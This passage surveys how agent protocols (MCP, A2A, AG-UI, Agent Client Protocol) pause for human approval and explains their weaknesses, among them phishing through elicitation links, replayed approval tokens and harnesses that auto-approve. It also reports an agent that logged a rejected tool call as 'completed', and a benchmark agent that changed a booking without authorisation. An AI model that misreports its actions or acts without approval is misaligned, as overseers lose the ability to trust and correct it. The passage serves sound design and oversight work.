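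In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 developers supervise agents on their own projects and divided the work into seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing by hand and updating reusable instructions. ParallelPilot mostly supports the first three. In online discussions, Park and colleagues found developers saving effort by planning more carefully, having other agents do some of the supervision, and writing down guidance they would otherwise repeat.

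## How agent protocols pause for a person

A dashboard can show that an agent is waiting only if the agent's software reports it. This is easy when one company makes all the software. But the deputy's agent runs in one company's harness, changes tables through a tool on the hosting company's server, and sends tax questions to an agent at the wholesaler's accountants. The hosting company's tool may need her permission, but it has no access to her screen. Without an agreed message for requesting permission, the tool can only go ahead, refuse, or wait for a reply that never comes.

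Developers could build a separate connection for each pair of products, but five harnesses and twenty tools would need a hundred of them. With a shared protocol, each product needs only one. Several protocols now include a human-in-the-loop primitive, a message or task state that lets an agent system wait for a person and then continue. Each covers a different link:

- The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to its tools.
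- Agent2Agent (A2A) connects an agent to other agents.
- The Agent User Interaction Protocol (AG-UI) connects an agent to the application in which a person uses it.
- The Agent Client Protocol connects a coding agent to a code editor.

The Agent Client Protocol, which is still in use, shares the abbreviation ACP with IBM's unrelated Agent Communication Protocol. According to Morph's *What Is the Agent Client Protocol?*, Zed Industries, which makes a code editor, released the Agent Client Protocol in August 2025. IBM's protocol linked agents to one another. IBM launched it in March 2025 and merged it into A2A that August, as Blair and Segal announced in *ACP Joins Forces with A2A* (2025).

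### Questions from a tool

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) tool runs on a server, and the harness calls it. Since June 2025, the server has been able to ask the user questions through a feature called elicitation. It sends a question and a description of the answer it needs, and the harness turns these into a form. The protocol limits forms to text, numbers, yes-or-no fields and choices from a list. The person can accept by submitting the form, decline, or cancel by closing it without choosing. A server might offer an alternative if the person declines, or ask again later if they cancel.

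The server can receive "accept" even when the person's answer is no. If the form has a yes-or-no field for deleting a table, and the deputy selects "no" and presses Submit, the server receives "accept" with the value "no" inside. A tool that checked only for "accept" would delete the table.

MCP forbids servers to request passwords, access keys or card details in a form, because the answers pass through the harness and could end up in the model's context or a log. In November 2025 it added a second mode, in which the server sends a web address and the person enters the secret on that page. The harness must show the full address and get the person's consent before opening it. In this mode, "accept" means the person agreed to open the page, but they may not have finished there.

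The web address creates a new opportunity for phishing. Suppose an attacker with her own account on the hosting company's tool starts a request to link it to a file store, and receives an address for granting access. She sends the address to the deputy, who uses the same tool. The deputy logs in to her own file store and grants access, thinking she is setting up her own account, but the tool links the deputy's files to the attacker's account. To prevent this, the server must check that the person who opens the page is the one who started the request, for example by comparing their login with the account that made the request.

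### Returning a question and repeating the call

In the original design, the server sent its question to the harness while the tool call was still open. A busy service runs on many machines, so the company had to either share records of open calls among them or route every reply to the machine that sent the question. Since the revision of 28 July 2026, the server instead ends the call by returning its question, and the harness makes the call again with the answer (Model Context Protocol, *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, 2026).

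Suppose the deputy's agent wants to delete `customers_trial`, a table left over from the first conversion.

1. The harness calls the deletion tool with the table's name.
2. The server leaves the table alone and returns a result of type "input_required". This contains the question "Delete customers_trial and its 38,000 rows?", a description of the expected answer, and a state token. The first request is now over.
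3. The harness shows the deputy the question and which server it came from. She answers yes.
4. The harness repeats the call with the same table name, a new request number, her answer and the unchanged token.
5. The server checks the answer and the token, deletes the table, and returns an ordinary result marked "complete".

The token is opaque, meaning only the server can interpret it, and the harness must return it unchanged. The token can hold whatever the server needs to continue, such as the deputy's identity and the table's name. Any of the company's machines can then handle the second call, even if the first machine has restarted. The harness can also save the token, so one program can make the original call and another can show the question.

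*Multi-round-trip requests*, Model Context Protocol's guide to its Python library, shows that much of this happens without the model. The library collects the answer and repeats the call automatically, up to ten times by default, and the code that called the tool receives only the final result. Unless the harness records the exchange separately, the agent's context will show that the table was deleted but not that the deputy approved it.

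The guide's sample tool asks the user which region to use, then creates a database there. If the user declines, the reply normally contains no data, and the sample code asks again. Repeated questions about a region would be irritating, but repeated requests to confirm a deletion would be worse, because a person might eventually press "yes" to stop them. A deletion tool should treat a decline as final.

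The server also can't check whether a person answered. In the same guide, a few lines of code accept the question and fill in a region without asking anyone. A harness could approve deletions the same way, perhaps because its user got tired of approving requests and turned off prompts. Some harnesses can't show questions at all, and a server must not send a question to a harness that hasn't declared support for it. The deletion tool would then have to refuse the call or delete the table without confirmation.

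### Replay and duplicate execution

The token passes through the harness, so a malicious or compromised harness could alter it, for example by substituting another table's name. The specification therefore requires servers to treat every token as if an attacker had written it. If the token affects what the server does or whom it lets in, the server must protect it with a cryptographic code that reveals any change.

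This code does not prevent replay, in which someone sends a genuine approval a second time. The specification recommends that the token also include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original call. These stop anyone from using the approval for another person or table, or after it expires. But suppose the token lasts ten minutes and the deputy approves the deletion at 10:00. At 10:03 the agent runs another trial conversion and creates a new `customers_trial`. If a copy of the approved call arrives at 10:05, the user and table name match and the token has not expired, so the server deletes the new table.

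According to the specification, these checks do not guarantee that an approval is used only once. A server that needs this guarantee has to enforce it itself, usually by recording the tokens it has already used. All its machines must share that record, so a tool that deletes tables still needs some of the shared storage that the new design otherwise avoids.

A short expiry time also limits how long the deputy can take to answer. If she replies after lunch, the server may reject the token, and she will have to confirm again. A long expiry time gives the situation more time to change. If another agent adds 5,000 rows to the table while the question is open, her "yes" still refers to the 38,000 rows she was told about. The server could guard against this by putting the row count in the token and asking again if the count has changed.

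An action can also happen twice without an attacker. Suppose the server deletes the table, but the connection breaks before the harness receives the result. The July revision removed the ability to reconnect to an interrupted response. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* states that the harness must send the call again under a new request number, so the server cannot use that number to recognise work it has already done. Repeating the deletion usually does no harm because the table is already gone, but repeating a payment sends the money twice. An agent may also repeat a payment after the harness restores an old checkpoint.

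To avoid a second payment, the server can put its own identifier in the token and store the result under that identifier. If the same token arrives again, the server should return the stored result. Rejecting the token would also prevent a second payment, but the agent might then report that the payment had failed.

A tool that acts before asking the user can cause another kind of duplicate. The second call repeats the first from the beginning, so a tool that emails the staff about a deletion and then asks for confirmation may email them twice. The harness might also never make the second call, for instance because the deputy closed the window. If the tool had locked the table before asking, the table could stay locked.

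### Tasks that wait for another agent's client

The tool in these examples does one thing and returns. An agent at another company may work for hours and need several answers. Google published A2A for such work in April 2025, and version 1.0 became final in March 2026. In *A2A v1.0* (2026), Ghumare explains that the protocol treats the remote agent as opaque. The delegating agent, which A2A calls the client, cannot see the other agent's tools, memory or plan. It sees the task's identifier, state, messages and results.

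Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the states. A ninth, "unspecified", covers tasks whose state is unknown.

| State | Meaning | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The remote agent has acknowledged the task. | The agent starts work. |
| Working | The agent is processing the task. | The task continues, waits or ends. |
| Input required | The agent needs more information from the user. | The client sends a message and the work continues. |
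| Auth required | The agent needs a credential or an approval. | Someone grants it, refuses it or negotiates. |
| Completed | The agent has finished successfully. | Nothing, as the task has ended. |
| Failed | The agent has stopped because of an error. | Nothing, as the task has ended. |
| Canceled | The task ended early because of a cancellation. | Nothing, as the task has ended. |
| Rejected | The agent has decided not to do the task. | Nothing, as the task has ended. |

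An agent can reject a task at the start, or later if it finds that it can't or won't continue. This gives agents a standard way to signal that they are dropping out, which is one of their duties under the Basic Compact, provided they recognise when they should.

By default, the call that starts a task returns when the task ends or pauses, so the delegating agent learns of a pause at once. For long jobs, it can ask for an immediate reply instead, but it then has to check the task regularly, keep a connection open for updates, or register a web address where the remote agent can post them. Otherwise, the accountants' agent could wait for days without the deputy knowing. Posted updates may also arrive more than once, so her harness should recognise repeats to avoid showing her the same question twice.

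The remote agent's developer determines whether a waiting task survives a restart. Ghumare points out that the standard software library keeps tasks in memory unless the developer connects a database. If the accountants update their server while a task is waiting for the deputy, the task may no longer exist when she answers.

A client can ask to cancel a task, but A2A does not guarantee that the task will be canceled. The task may already have finished, or the remote agent may not be able to stop at that stage. The deputy's harness should check the returned task state before reporting to her that the work has stopped.

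### How a request travels up a chain

Suppose the accountants' agent has to verify 14 tax exemption certificates and asks a certificate registry's agent to look them up. The registry charges £5 for each lookup. Its agent marks the task "auth required" and explains that the total will be £70.

The accountants' agent can refuse the charge, question it, or approve it if it has the authority. It can also set its own task to "auth required", which passes the request up to the deputy's agent. Two tasks are then waiting, and the deputy's harness can show her the request, even though the registry's agent has no direct connection to her.

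If the deputy's approval includes a credential, such as a payment authorisation, every agent that passes it down the chain could read it. A2A therefore recommends sending the credential straight to the agent that asked for it, for example through the registry's own web page. The registry's agent may then resume work immediately, without any message through the chain. The other agents have to keep track of its task, or they will keep showing the deputy a request she has already dealt with.

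The next day, the accountants' agent sends another message on the same task with a fifteenth certificate. A2A does not specify whether the deputy's approval covers it. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* quotes the working draft of the specification, which does not define an authorisation's scope, its representation, how long it is valid or how someone can revoke it. The draft does forbid an agent to treat the change to "auth required" as permission for anything, or to assume that a credential from one pause covers later messages on the same task. The registry's agent therefore has to ask again unless the registry, the issuer of the credential or an agreed extension to A2A has defined a broader approval.

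AGNTCY, a project that develops identity software for agents, regards this gap as deliberate. Organisations have their own rules about who may approve what, and a protocol that imposed one set would not suit them all. But the gap is hard to fill because an A2A request has no fixed field for the operation. An MCP call includes the tool's name, so a company can require approval for every call to the deletion tool. An A2A message might read "please tidy up the old customer data", and the software that enforces the rules would have to infer the deletion from the wording.

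AGNTCY proposes a short-lived authorisation that names the permitted action, resource and task, but its own service does not yet issue one. Even such an authorisation could not enforce the deputy's purpose. She may approve the lookups so that every customer gets a correct bill, but a server can check only whether a request is for the named action on the named resource. Her purpose still matters to the person deciding, who needs to know both what they originally asked for and what the last agent in the chain is now requesting.

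### Ending a run and starting another

AG-UI covers the link between the agent and the application on the deputy's screen. It divides an agent's work into runs, and the application receives a stream of events during each run. When the agent needs a person, it ends the run with the outcome "interrupt" instead of "success". Despite its name, an interrupt is a pause, because the agent initiates it. AG-UI's *Interrupts* specifies that each interrupt contains an identifier and a reason, and may also include a message for the person, the form the answer should take and an expiry time.

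The application continues the work by starting a new run in the same thread, the protocol's term for a conversation, and including a list of replies, each marked "resolved" or "cancelled". Like MCP's "accept", "resolved" can contain a refusal. If the deputy refuses an action, the application sends "resolved" with "approved: false" inside. "Cancelled" means she abandoned the question without answering.

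She can also approve an action with changes. Suppose the agent proposes an email to a school about its new account numbers, and she wants to correct one sentence. If the agent has offered this option, the application can let her edit the email and return it to the agent as approved. This directs the agent more precisely than a refusal. The edited inputs replace all the original inputs, so the application must resend the recipient and subject along with the new text. The record keeps the agent's proposal, her edit and the result, so later readers can see which words were hers.

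If a run ends with several pauses, the next run must address them all. With three emails waiting, the deputy can approve two and cancel the third, but she can't approve two now and leave the third until she has spoken to the school. Open pauses also block any other input to the thread. This avoids the confusion of her telling the agent to use a new address format and then approving an email it wrote earlier.

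However, the rule makes it harder to clear up a doubt. If the deputy wants to know which accounts the email refers to, she can't ask the agent in that thread while the request is open. She has to cancel the request, ask her question, and wait for the agent to propose the email again. In Clark and Schaefer's terms, the rule prevents a repair before she accepts or refuses. A2A allows one, because an agent should accept messages about a task while it waits for authorisation.

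Read literally, the rules also leave a thread stuck once a pause has expired. Every open pause blocks the thread until the application addresses it, but the application must not answer a pause after its expiry time, and the agent must return an error if it does. AG-UI's *Interrupts and Resume*, a draft of version 1.0, would solve this by letting the application abandon an expired pause but not approve it. The draft's wording may still change.

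In AG-UI, an agent must be able to receive the same reply twice without harm, so if the connection fails after the deputy approves an email, the application can safely send her approval again. A2A allows agents to use a message's identifier to detect repeats but does not require them to.

Before a paused run ends, the agent must also send the application the messages and any state needed to continue. Some agent frameworks save a snapshot of the running program and restore it, while others rebuild the context from the messages. The person should see the same behaviour either way.

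AG-UI's connector for LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, leaves the new "interrupt" outcome off by default because older applications fail to resume their runs when they receive it.

### Permission in a code editor

The Agent Client Protocol lets a coding agent ask a programmer for permission inside their editor. Before a sensitive tool call, the agent sends the editor a list of options. The editor shows these to the programmer and returns their choice, according to the documentation for *agent-client-protocol 0.3.0*, an early version of the protocol's software library.

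The user may stop the work while a request for approval is still open. In the early version of the Agent Client Protocol, the editor must then answer the request with "cancelled". In the draft of version 2, which the protocol's developers first published in July 2026, the agent must stop waiting and treat the request as not approved. Tasks that the agent has listed as background work keep running after the user stops the foreground work.

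These rules help only if products follow them. In the thread *ACP: permission rejection not reported to client* on its user forum, Cursor, which makes an editor, acknowledged a report that its agent never sent the permission request, so the editor could not show it. The agent also reported a rejected tool call as "completed", so a user who checked the log would have believed the action had taken place.

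The table compares pauses in the four protocols.

| Protocol | Who can start a pause | What the person can reply | What state survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | The server that runs the tool, in response to a call | Submit a form, decline or cancel; for secrets, agree to open a web page and enter them there | The original call and the state token, which the harness sends back |
| A2A | The remote agent, and any agent above it that passes the request on | Answer, correct, negotiate or refuse by message; give a credential directly to the agent that needs it | The task, with its identifier, messages and results, if the remote agent stores them permanently |
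| AG-UI | The agent, by ending its run | Answer in the requested form, approve, refuse, approve with edits where the agent allows it, or abandon the question | The thread, its messages and the state that the agent sent before the run ended |
| Agent Client Protocol | The coding agent, before a sensitive tool call | Choose one of the options or cancel the work | The work in progress, which stays open while the agent waits |

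## What the agent protocols cannot express

The protocols have detailed rules for how an agent gets something from a person, but few for how a person changes what an agent is already doing. For example, the accountants' agent is halfway through checking the 14 exemption certificates when the deputy learns that two of the schools have closed, and she wants it to skip those two and carry on with the rest. The agent hasn't asked her anything, so she can't give this instruction as an answer.

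### Redirecting work that is already running

The human-in-the-loop primitives in MCP, AG-UI and the Agent Client Protocol are all pauses that an agent or tool has to start. During a pause in AG-UI, for example, the deputy can rewrite an email that the agent proposes to send, but she can't use the same mechanism to change an email that the agent is still writing.

A2A comes closest to what she needs. Its specification lets a client send further messages about an unfinished task to "continue or refine" it. In an example from *A2A protocol*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user asks a booking agent for a hotel room in Lake Tahoe and, after the agent starts work, adds "Book it for the 19th of this month". The message includes the hotel task's identifier so that the agent doesn't apply the date to a flight it is also booking. The deputy could send "Skip the two closed schools" in the same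 way.

However, A2A permits agents to accept such messages but does not require them to. An agent's public description, its Agent Card, declares whether it supports features such as streaming, but not whether it takes corrections during a task. The protocol also does not specify when the agent should read the message or what it should do about work it has already finished. If the deputy wants to be sure, she can ask the agent to cancel the task and then start a new one, although the agent may be unable to stop. A2A has no operation for suspending a task.

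*An Agent-Human Interaction Overlay for Task Protocols* (Okutomi, 2026) treats suspending, resuming, cancelling, taking over and correcting as separate operations, each with its own authorisation. A task counts as suspended only once the system has confirmed that the work has stopped, because a request to stop may get lost. When a person takes over, the system that carries out the actions rejects later commands from whoever held control before, so an agent that missed the handover can't keep changing accounts. As of August 2026, these controls existed only in development code, which did not yet connect to any outside system that could carry out the actions.

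### Opaque execution

To redirect the accountants' agent, the deputy also has to know what that agent is doing. But under A2A's principle of opaque execution, the agent doesn't have to reveal its plans or reasoning.

There are good reasons to keep agents opaque to one another. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* argues that opacity helps protect private data and intellectual property. The accountants may have spent years developing their checks for invalid certificates, and a full log of their agent's work could reveal those checks to a competitor, along with other clients' affairs. Opacity also helps security, since an attacker learns less about the agent's tools and how to misuse them. It keeps vendors independent too. *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol*, the project's own introduction, describes agents that different companies build on different frameworks. If the deputy's harness relied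 on the format of the accountants' internal plans, it could break whenever they changed their software.

The protocols' limits make agents harder to observe. An agent's task state is "working" whether it is checking the ninth certificate or has spent an hour retrying a failed login. Suppose the agent accepts certificates that expired within the past year. If the deputy could read its plan, she might object before it started. Instead, she receives the result "14 certificates valid", which doesn't show that the agent counts some expired certificates as valid.

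But A2A lets an agent describe its progress in messages and return structured data with its results. The deputy needs each certificate's expiry date, the registry's record number and any assumption the agent made. She doesn't need the agent's reasoning text, which may omit what drove its decisions anyway. The accountants could supply what she needs without revealing how their agent works, but the protocol doesn't require them to, so she would have to ask for it in her request or her company would have to put it in the contract. A2A does let several people follow the same task and receive the same events in the same order, so the manager and her deputy could at least see the same updates.

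An agent's behavior is also hard to predict from its Agent Card. The card lists the agent's skills with sample requests, which Ghumare calls "closer to product copy than to documentation". He means this as advice to developers, because other agents read the card to decide where to send work. A company has little reason to list there the tasks its agent gets wrong.

### Answers without evidence of understanding

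None of these protocols records whether a person understood what they approved. Several newer designs record the person's answer more reliably. *Introducing HARP*, which presents a protocol for authorising agents' actions, points out that a person may approve "run tests" while the system runs a different command. Twilio's *Introducing A2H* (2026) describes signed evidence that links a request to the person's consent and to the action that followed. Such a record could prove that the deputy approved deleting `customers_trial`, but she might still have believed that the table was empty.

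A tool could use an MCP form to require more than a yes, for example by having the user type the number of rows she is about to delete. That would show she had noticed the number, but not that she knew what the rows contained.

In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) propose a shared workspace that records how people and agents assign, review and hand over work. When a reviewer changes an agent's draft, CHAP stores the exact change and the reason for it. In one example, a reviewer makes a refund email warmer, adds a goodwill credit and notes that the original tone was too procedural for a customer of eight years. The record can also show whether the reviewer only improved the wording or changed the decision itself. If most changes only improve the wording, the agent's judgement is probably sound but its writing needs work.

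A reasoned correction is better evidence of understanding than a click on "approve", much as a paraphrase is better evidence than "uh huh". But a plain approval in CHAP provides no evidence that the person understood what they approved. Shahid and colleagues state that the protocol does not defend against a person who approves without reading.

People also need a way to correct an answer they later realise was wrong. Okutomi's design keeps questions, responses, corrections and withdrawals as separate permanent entries. If the deputy answers a question and corrects herself an hour later, the history shows both answers and which one replaced the other. Correcting the answer does not change work the agent has already started, so she has to request that change separately.

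The deputy has just as little evidence of what the agent has kept from earlier conversations. A2A groups related tasks under a context identifier, which an agent may use to keep their history. The agent may also delete that history under its own policy, which it should document. Suppose she explains on Monday that academies count as schools, then sends a new task on Thursday with the same identifier. The identifier doesn't show whether the agent still has her explanation, so she should repeat it.

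### The June 2026 gap analysis

Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, asked whether agents could use existing protocols to make collective decisions under an organisation's rules. They examined MCP, A2A, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, the Agent Network Protocol (which routes messages between agents) and ERC-8004 (a draft standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain). They looked for six features: membership, structured debate, voting, a record of dissent, escalation to a human and an audit trail. They gave each protocol two points for every feature it fully supported and one for every feature it partially supported. No protocol scored more than 2 out of 12, and all five scored zero for escalation to a human.

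Kang and Diponegoro define escalation as having both conditions and mechanisms for sending a decision to a human authority. They don't count MCP's elicitation because it only asks a user for input. Their assessment of A2A doesn't discuss its "input required" and "auth required" states, although the second can be a request for approval. Elicitation and both A2A states are mechanisms for getting a question to a person. Under their criteria, a protocol that meets part of a definition has partial support, so MCP and A2A arguably deserved one point each.

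The finding is sound about conditions and authority. Neither protocol specifies which decisions must go to a person or how to find the right person. When the registry's request for £70 reaches the deputy, the "auth required" state doesn't show whether she is allowed to spend the wholesaler's money. In a small company, the person using the harness is usually the right one to ask, but in a bank with hundreds of agents they may not be. In Kang and Diponegoro's sample escalation message, a compliance decision goes to a named vice-president when the agents' average confidence falls below 0.6. The message includes the disputed claim and an agent's dissent.

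The analysis covers A2A version 1.0.1 and the MCP schema of November 2025. MCP's July 2026 revision has since changed how a server returns a question, but this change does not establish who has the authority to answer it. IBM's protocol had merged into A2A ten months before the analysis. The five protocols analyzed do not include AG-UI or the Agent Client Protocol.

### Proposals for reaching the right person

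*A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes an Agent-to-Human protocol, unrelated to Twilio's protocol of the same name. Each person has a "Human Card" listing their expertise, availability and contact channels, and agents search these cards much as they search for tools. An agent contacts someone when its confidence falls below a threshold, when an action is irreversible, or when it is stuck in a loop or has used up its permitted steps. Agents can send four types of message.

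| Message type | Purpose | Expected reply | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Authorise a high-risk action | Allow or deny | Halts immediately |
| Clarification | Choose between several valid options | One of the options | Pauses the current thread of work |
| Solicitation | Supply missing information | Text, a file or structured data | Waits for the information |
| Notification | Report progress or completion | None needed | Continues |

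The types usefully separate a request for permission from a request for information, but a person can't use any of them to start an exchange. The examples of missing information include access keys, which MCP forbids servers to request in a form.

The evidence is one simulated case in which a GPT-4 agent has to fix a memory leak in an online checkout service. The agent finds an engineer called Bob through his card, asks him which of two configuration files to change, and gets his permission before restarting the service. Liang and colleagues contrast this with an ordinary agent, which they say would guess or get stuck, but they report no measurements for either agent.

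The confidence threshold is the weakest trigger. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, coding agents' confidence barely distinguished successes from failures, so a threshold would send people many sound actions to review and let many faulty ones through.

*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes moving these decisions into a separate service that all of a company's agents share. An agent sends the service its proposed action and the relevant facts. The service decides when a person needs to be involved, who that is, what kind of response to request and where to reach them. It can also look up facts in the company's systems, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's account. The agent either checks back for the decision or receives it automatically.

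A company could then change its approval rules once instead of in every agent. But the service works only if agents call it when they should. Cheng and Cheng also suggest that repeated approvals may show which decisions are safe to automate. People often approve requests without reading them, though, so a long run of approvals may show only that nobody was checking. Cheng and Cheng report no evaluation of the service.

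Sato (2026), in *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems*, assigns escalation to the runtime, the software that controls what an agent can do. When a trigger fires, the runtime freezes the agent's session and sends a request to the first person on an ordered list. If it can't deliver the request, or the person doesn't answer in time, it tries the next person. The agent cannot opt out, and some triggers, such as a company rule or a monitored value reaching a limit, apply however confident the agent is.

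The person can approve the action, approve it with constraints, substitute another action, end the session or ask for more time. If they substitute an action, the runtime must not carry out the original. The runtime checks the new action against company policy, and if it is forbidden, the person can choose again. These options give people more control than a yes-or-no question, but they are available only after a trigger has frozen the session. A person's wish to change course is not a standard trigger.

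One trigger provides the early warning that agents usually fail to give. In Sato's example, a user asks an agent to research a subject, write a report and email it to clients. The job needs 95,000 tokens, the units of text that a model processes, but only 45,000 remain. The user learns from the request that the agent can finish the research but not the report, and can choose to stop after the research, buy more tokens, or wait seven hours for the allowance to reset. Such a warning is feasible because a budget is much easier to measure than an agent's chance of making a mistake.

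These proposals are at very different stages.

| Proposal | What it adds | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | A directory of people and four message types | One simulated case |
| Twilio | Five message types, including a handover to human support, and signed evidence of consent | A demonstration of approval requests; in February 2026, a way to revoke approvals was still only planned |
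| Cheng and Cheng | A shared service for involving people | A design with two interfaces, without reported tests |
| Sato | A frozen session and an ordered list of people | An individual's draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has not adopted it |
| Shahid and colleagues | A shared record of work, with commands to suspend it, resume it and roll it back | Two working versions, in different programming languages, that pass the same tests |
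| *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* | Responses between allowing and refusing, such as changing an action or narrowing the agent's permissions | A tested policy engine, but no test of the full system with a live agent |
| Okutomi | Separate operations for suspending, taking over and correcting work, and a permanent history of answers | Public code for the history; development code for controlling running work |

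CHAP is the most developed of these proposals. Its tests show that different programs can exchange its messages correctly, but not that it helps people direct agents better. None of the other proposals includes a user study either.

Merging the tax-exempt accounts would probably not have set off any of the triggers based on doubt, irreversible actions or exhausted resources. A rule could have sent every merge to the billing department for review, but someone would first have had to realise that merging customers was a billing decision.

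## Whether agents should be teammates at all

The interfaces and protocols described so far help the billing manager work with her agent, but the wholesaler might doubt that she should have to. It might prefer an agent good enough to leave alone, or plain software that does what she tells it. The case for building agents as team players rests on four claims:

1. People will keep some part of the work, or the responsibility for it.
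2. Their work and the agent's will therefore be interdependent.
3. Interdependent work needs observability, predictability, directability and common ground.
4. Machines can supply these at a cost below the benefit.

*No AI Is an Island* (Johnson and Vera, 2019) defends most of this argument. Johnson and Vera call the knowledge, skills and strategies needed to manage interdependence "teaming intelligence", and hold that machines need more of it as they become more capable. But the argument applies only to jobs for which all four claims are true, and critics have disputed each claim.

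### Whether people will still be needed

As agents improve, they need people less, and this has weakened one of Johnson and Vera's examples. They contrasted Tesla, which kept the driver involved and had sold cars for years, with Waymo, which had designed its cars to work without a driver and had no commercial product. Waymo has since carried paying passengers with nobody at the wheel.

Experiments also give the objection some support. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 that measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. They expressed each result as an effect size:

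$$g = J\,\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{both}} - \max(\bar{x}_{\text{person}},\,\bar{x}_{\text{AI}})}{s}.$$

The numerator is the average score of the person and AI together minus the average score of whichever did better alone. Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores, and $J$ is a small correction for experiments with few participants. A negative value means the better of the two should have worked alone.

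In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with almost entirely different studies.

| Person and AI together, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI thus helped people on average, but in many experiments people working with AI did worse than the AI alone. In the 2024 analysis, the combination outperformed both the person and the AI when the person alone was better than the AI (+0.46), and did worse than the AI when the AI alone was better (−0.54). Both patterns appeared in one experiment. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the same AI design 73%, and the two together 90%.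 Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on the AI.

If that is right, a person's involvement will do harm in more tasks as AI improves. Deciding whether to approve commands may already be one of those tasks, since Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did.

The results are weaker evidence against working together than they look, because in more than 95% of the combinations in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and the person made the final decision. This arrangement is close to the computer consultant that Woods criticised in 1985, whose user could only accept or override its answer. Only three of the experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was positive (+0.22) but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In the 2026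 analysis, experiments that divided the work had better results on both comparisons, but they may also have differed in other ways.

The 2024 analysis also left out tasks that a person or an AI could do only with the other's help. The database migration is arguably one of these, because the manager can't write the conversion and the agent doesn't know the tax rule.

The 2026 figure for the better of the two comes from only 54 experiments, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, is more favourable, with most studies reporting benefits for human-AI teams. But those studies defined effectiveness inconsistently, and a team that beats a doctor working alone may still do worse than the AI alone.

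Averages also give little information about what happens when automation fails. Nash (2024), in *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, studied this with the VOID, a collection of more than 10,000 software incident reports. A keyword search found 459 reports that might involve automation, and Nash analysed 189 of them in detail. In 75% of those, people had to intervene to resolve the incident. Sometimes the automation had caused the problem or made it harder to fix.

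That figure doesn't mean automation needs human help three times out of four, because faults it repairs before anyone notices usually go unreported. Most of the reports also concern older kinds of automation, such as programs that spread traffic across servers, so they can't show how often today's agents need help. They do show that heavily automated companies still needed people who understood their systems well enough to repair them.

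Responsibility is harder to automate away than work. If the new database overcharges a school, the school will complain to the wholesaler, even if the agent usually merges rows correctly. But responsibility alone doesn't make the manager's work and the agent's interdependent. A company can be responsible for a machine without working alongside it, as a landlord is for a lift that an engineer inspects once a year.

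### Handing over the whole job

The manager and the agent would have little to coordinate if she could describe the database she wanted, leave the agent to build it, and check the result. People often delegate this way, and it works when they can state the requirements in advance, check the result with little effort, and throw it away if it is wrong.

Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, argue that agents break these conditions because nobody can fully specify their actions beforehand or fully verify them afterwards. This argument is theoretical and too sweeping. A programmer who asks for a faster sorting routine can test the result without knowing how the agent produced it.

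NASA's experience with a planning program shows what can go wrong when work is harder to specify. Johnson and Vera describe how engineers on the Mars rover mission had to enter 500 to 700 activities and a similar number of constraints, then press a "Plan All" button. The program produced the plan that got the most science out of the available resources. But the engineers couldn't express every constraint in a form the program accepted, and it rearranged their activities so thoroughly that they could hardly check or change the plan. They called the program "the blender", and the mission nearly dropped it before the rovers landed.

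The engineers asked for a way to pin activities in place, and the designers added one. After watching the engineers plan, the designers decided that pinning did not solve the real problem, so they changed the algorithm to move the engineers' activities as little as possible while still improving the plan. The teams then produced plans much faster than expected, and later missions kept the program. Vera helped lead the development of such software at NASA, so this is an insider's account, with no measured comparison. Still, it shows that even software with a precisely defined goal can need continual direction, because the goal leaves out things its users know.

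*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the downsides of delegation by running the same tasks with different amounts of human control. In one task, a customer wanted to move a booking to the cheapest flight on the following day. When the agent worked alone, it kept the original business-class cabin and changed the booking without authorisation. When it worked as an equal partner, it asked which cabin the customer wanted, learned it was economy, and got permission before making the change. The agent also succeeded when the customer led the work, but the conversation took 50% more turns.

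In a benchmark covering six kinds of work, a language model played the person working with the agent. When the two worked as equal partners, they completed, in the best case, 65.4% of the tasks that agents had failed alone. Giving the simulated person still more control brought smaller gains and sometimes made the results worse. Some tasks deliberately withheld information that only the simulated person had, so the benchmark can't show how many real jobs depend on such information.

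The manager can settle the question separately for each part of the migration. She can let the agent convert the copy, because she can discard a bad one. Before she hands over the decision about which accounts to merge, though, she has to realise that the agent needs her tax rule.

### Tools and teammates

Even when the work is interdependent, the manager may still want a good tool instead of a teammate. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has long argued that designers should build powerful tools that people control, and that high automation is compatible with high human control. In 2007, Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass objected to the word "teammate" itself, arguing that robots lack the humanlike mental models and sense of self that human teams rely on, so people would find them untrustworthy as teammates.

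Much of the dispute is about whether to call agents "teammates". Klein and colleagues would not have disagreed much with Shneiderman, since they doubted that machines could enter fully into a Basic Compact. Shneiderman wants users to see what a system is doing and to control it, which amounts to observability and directability.

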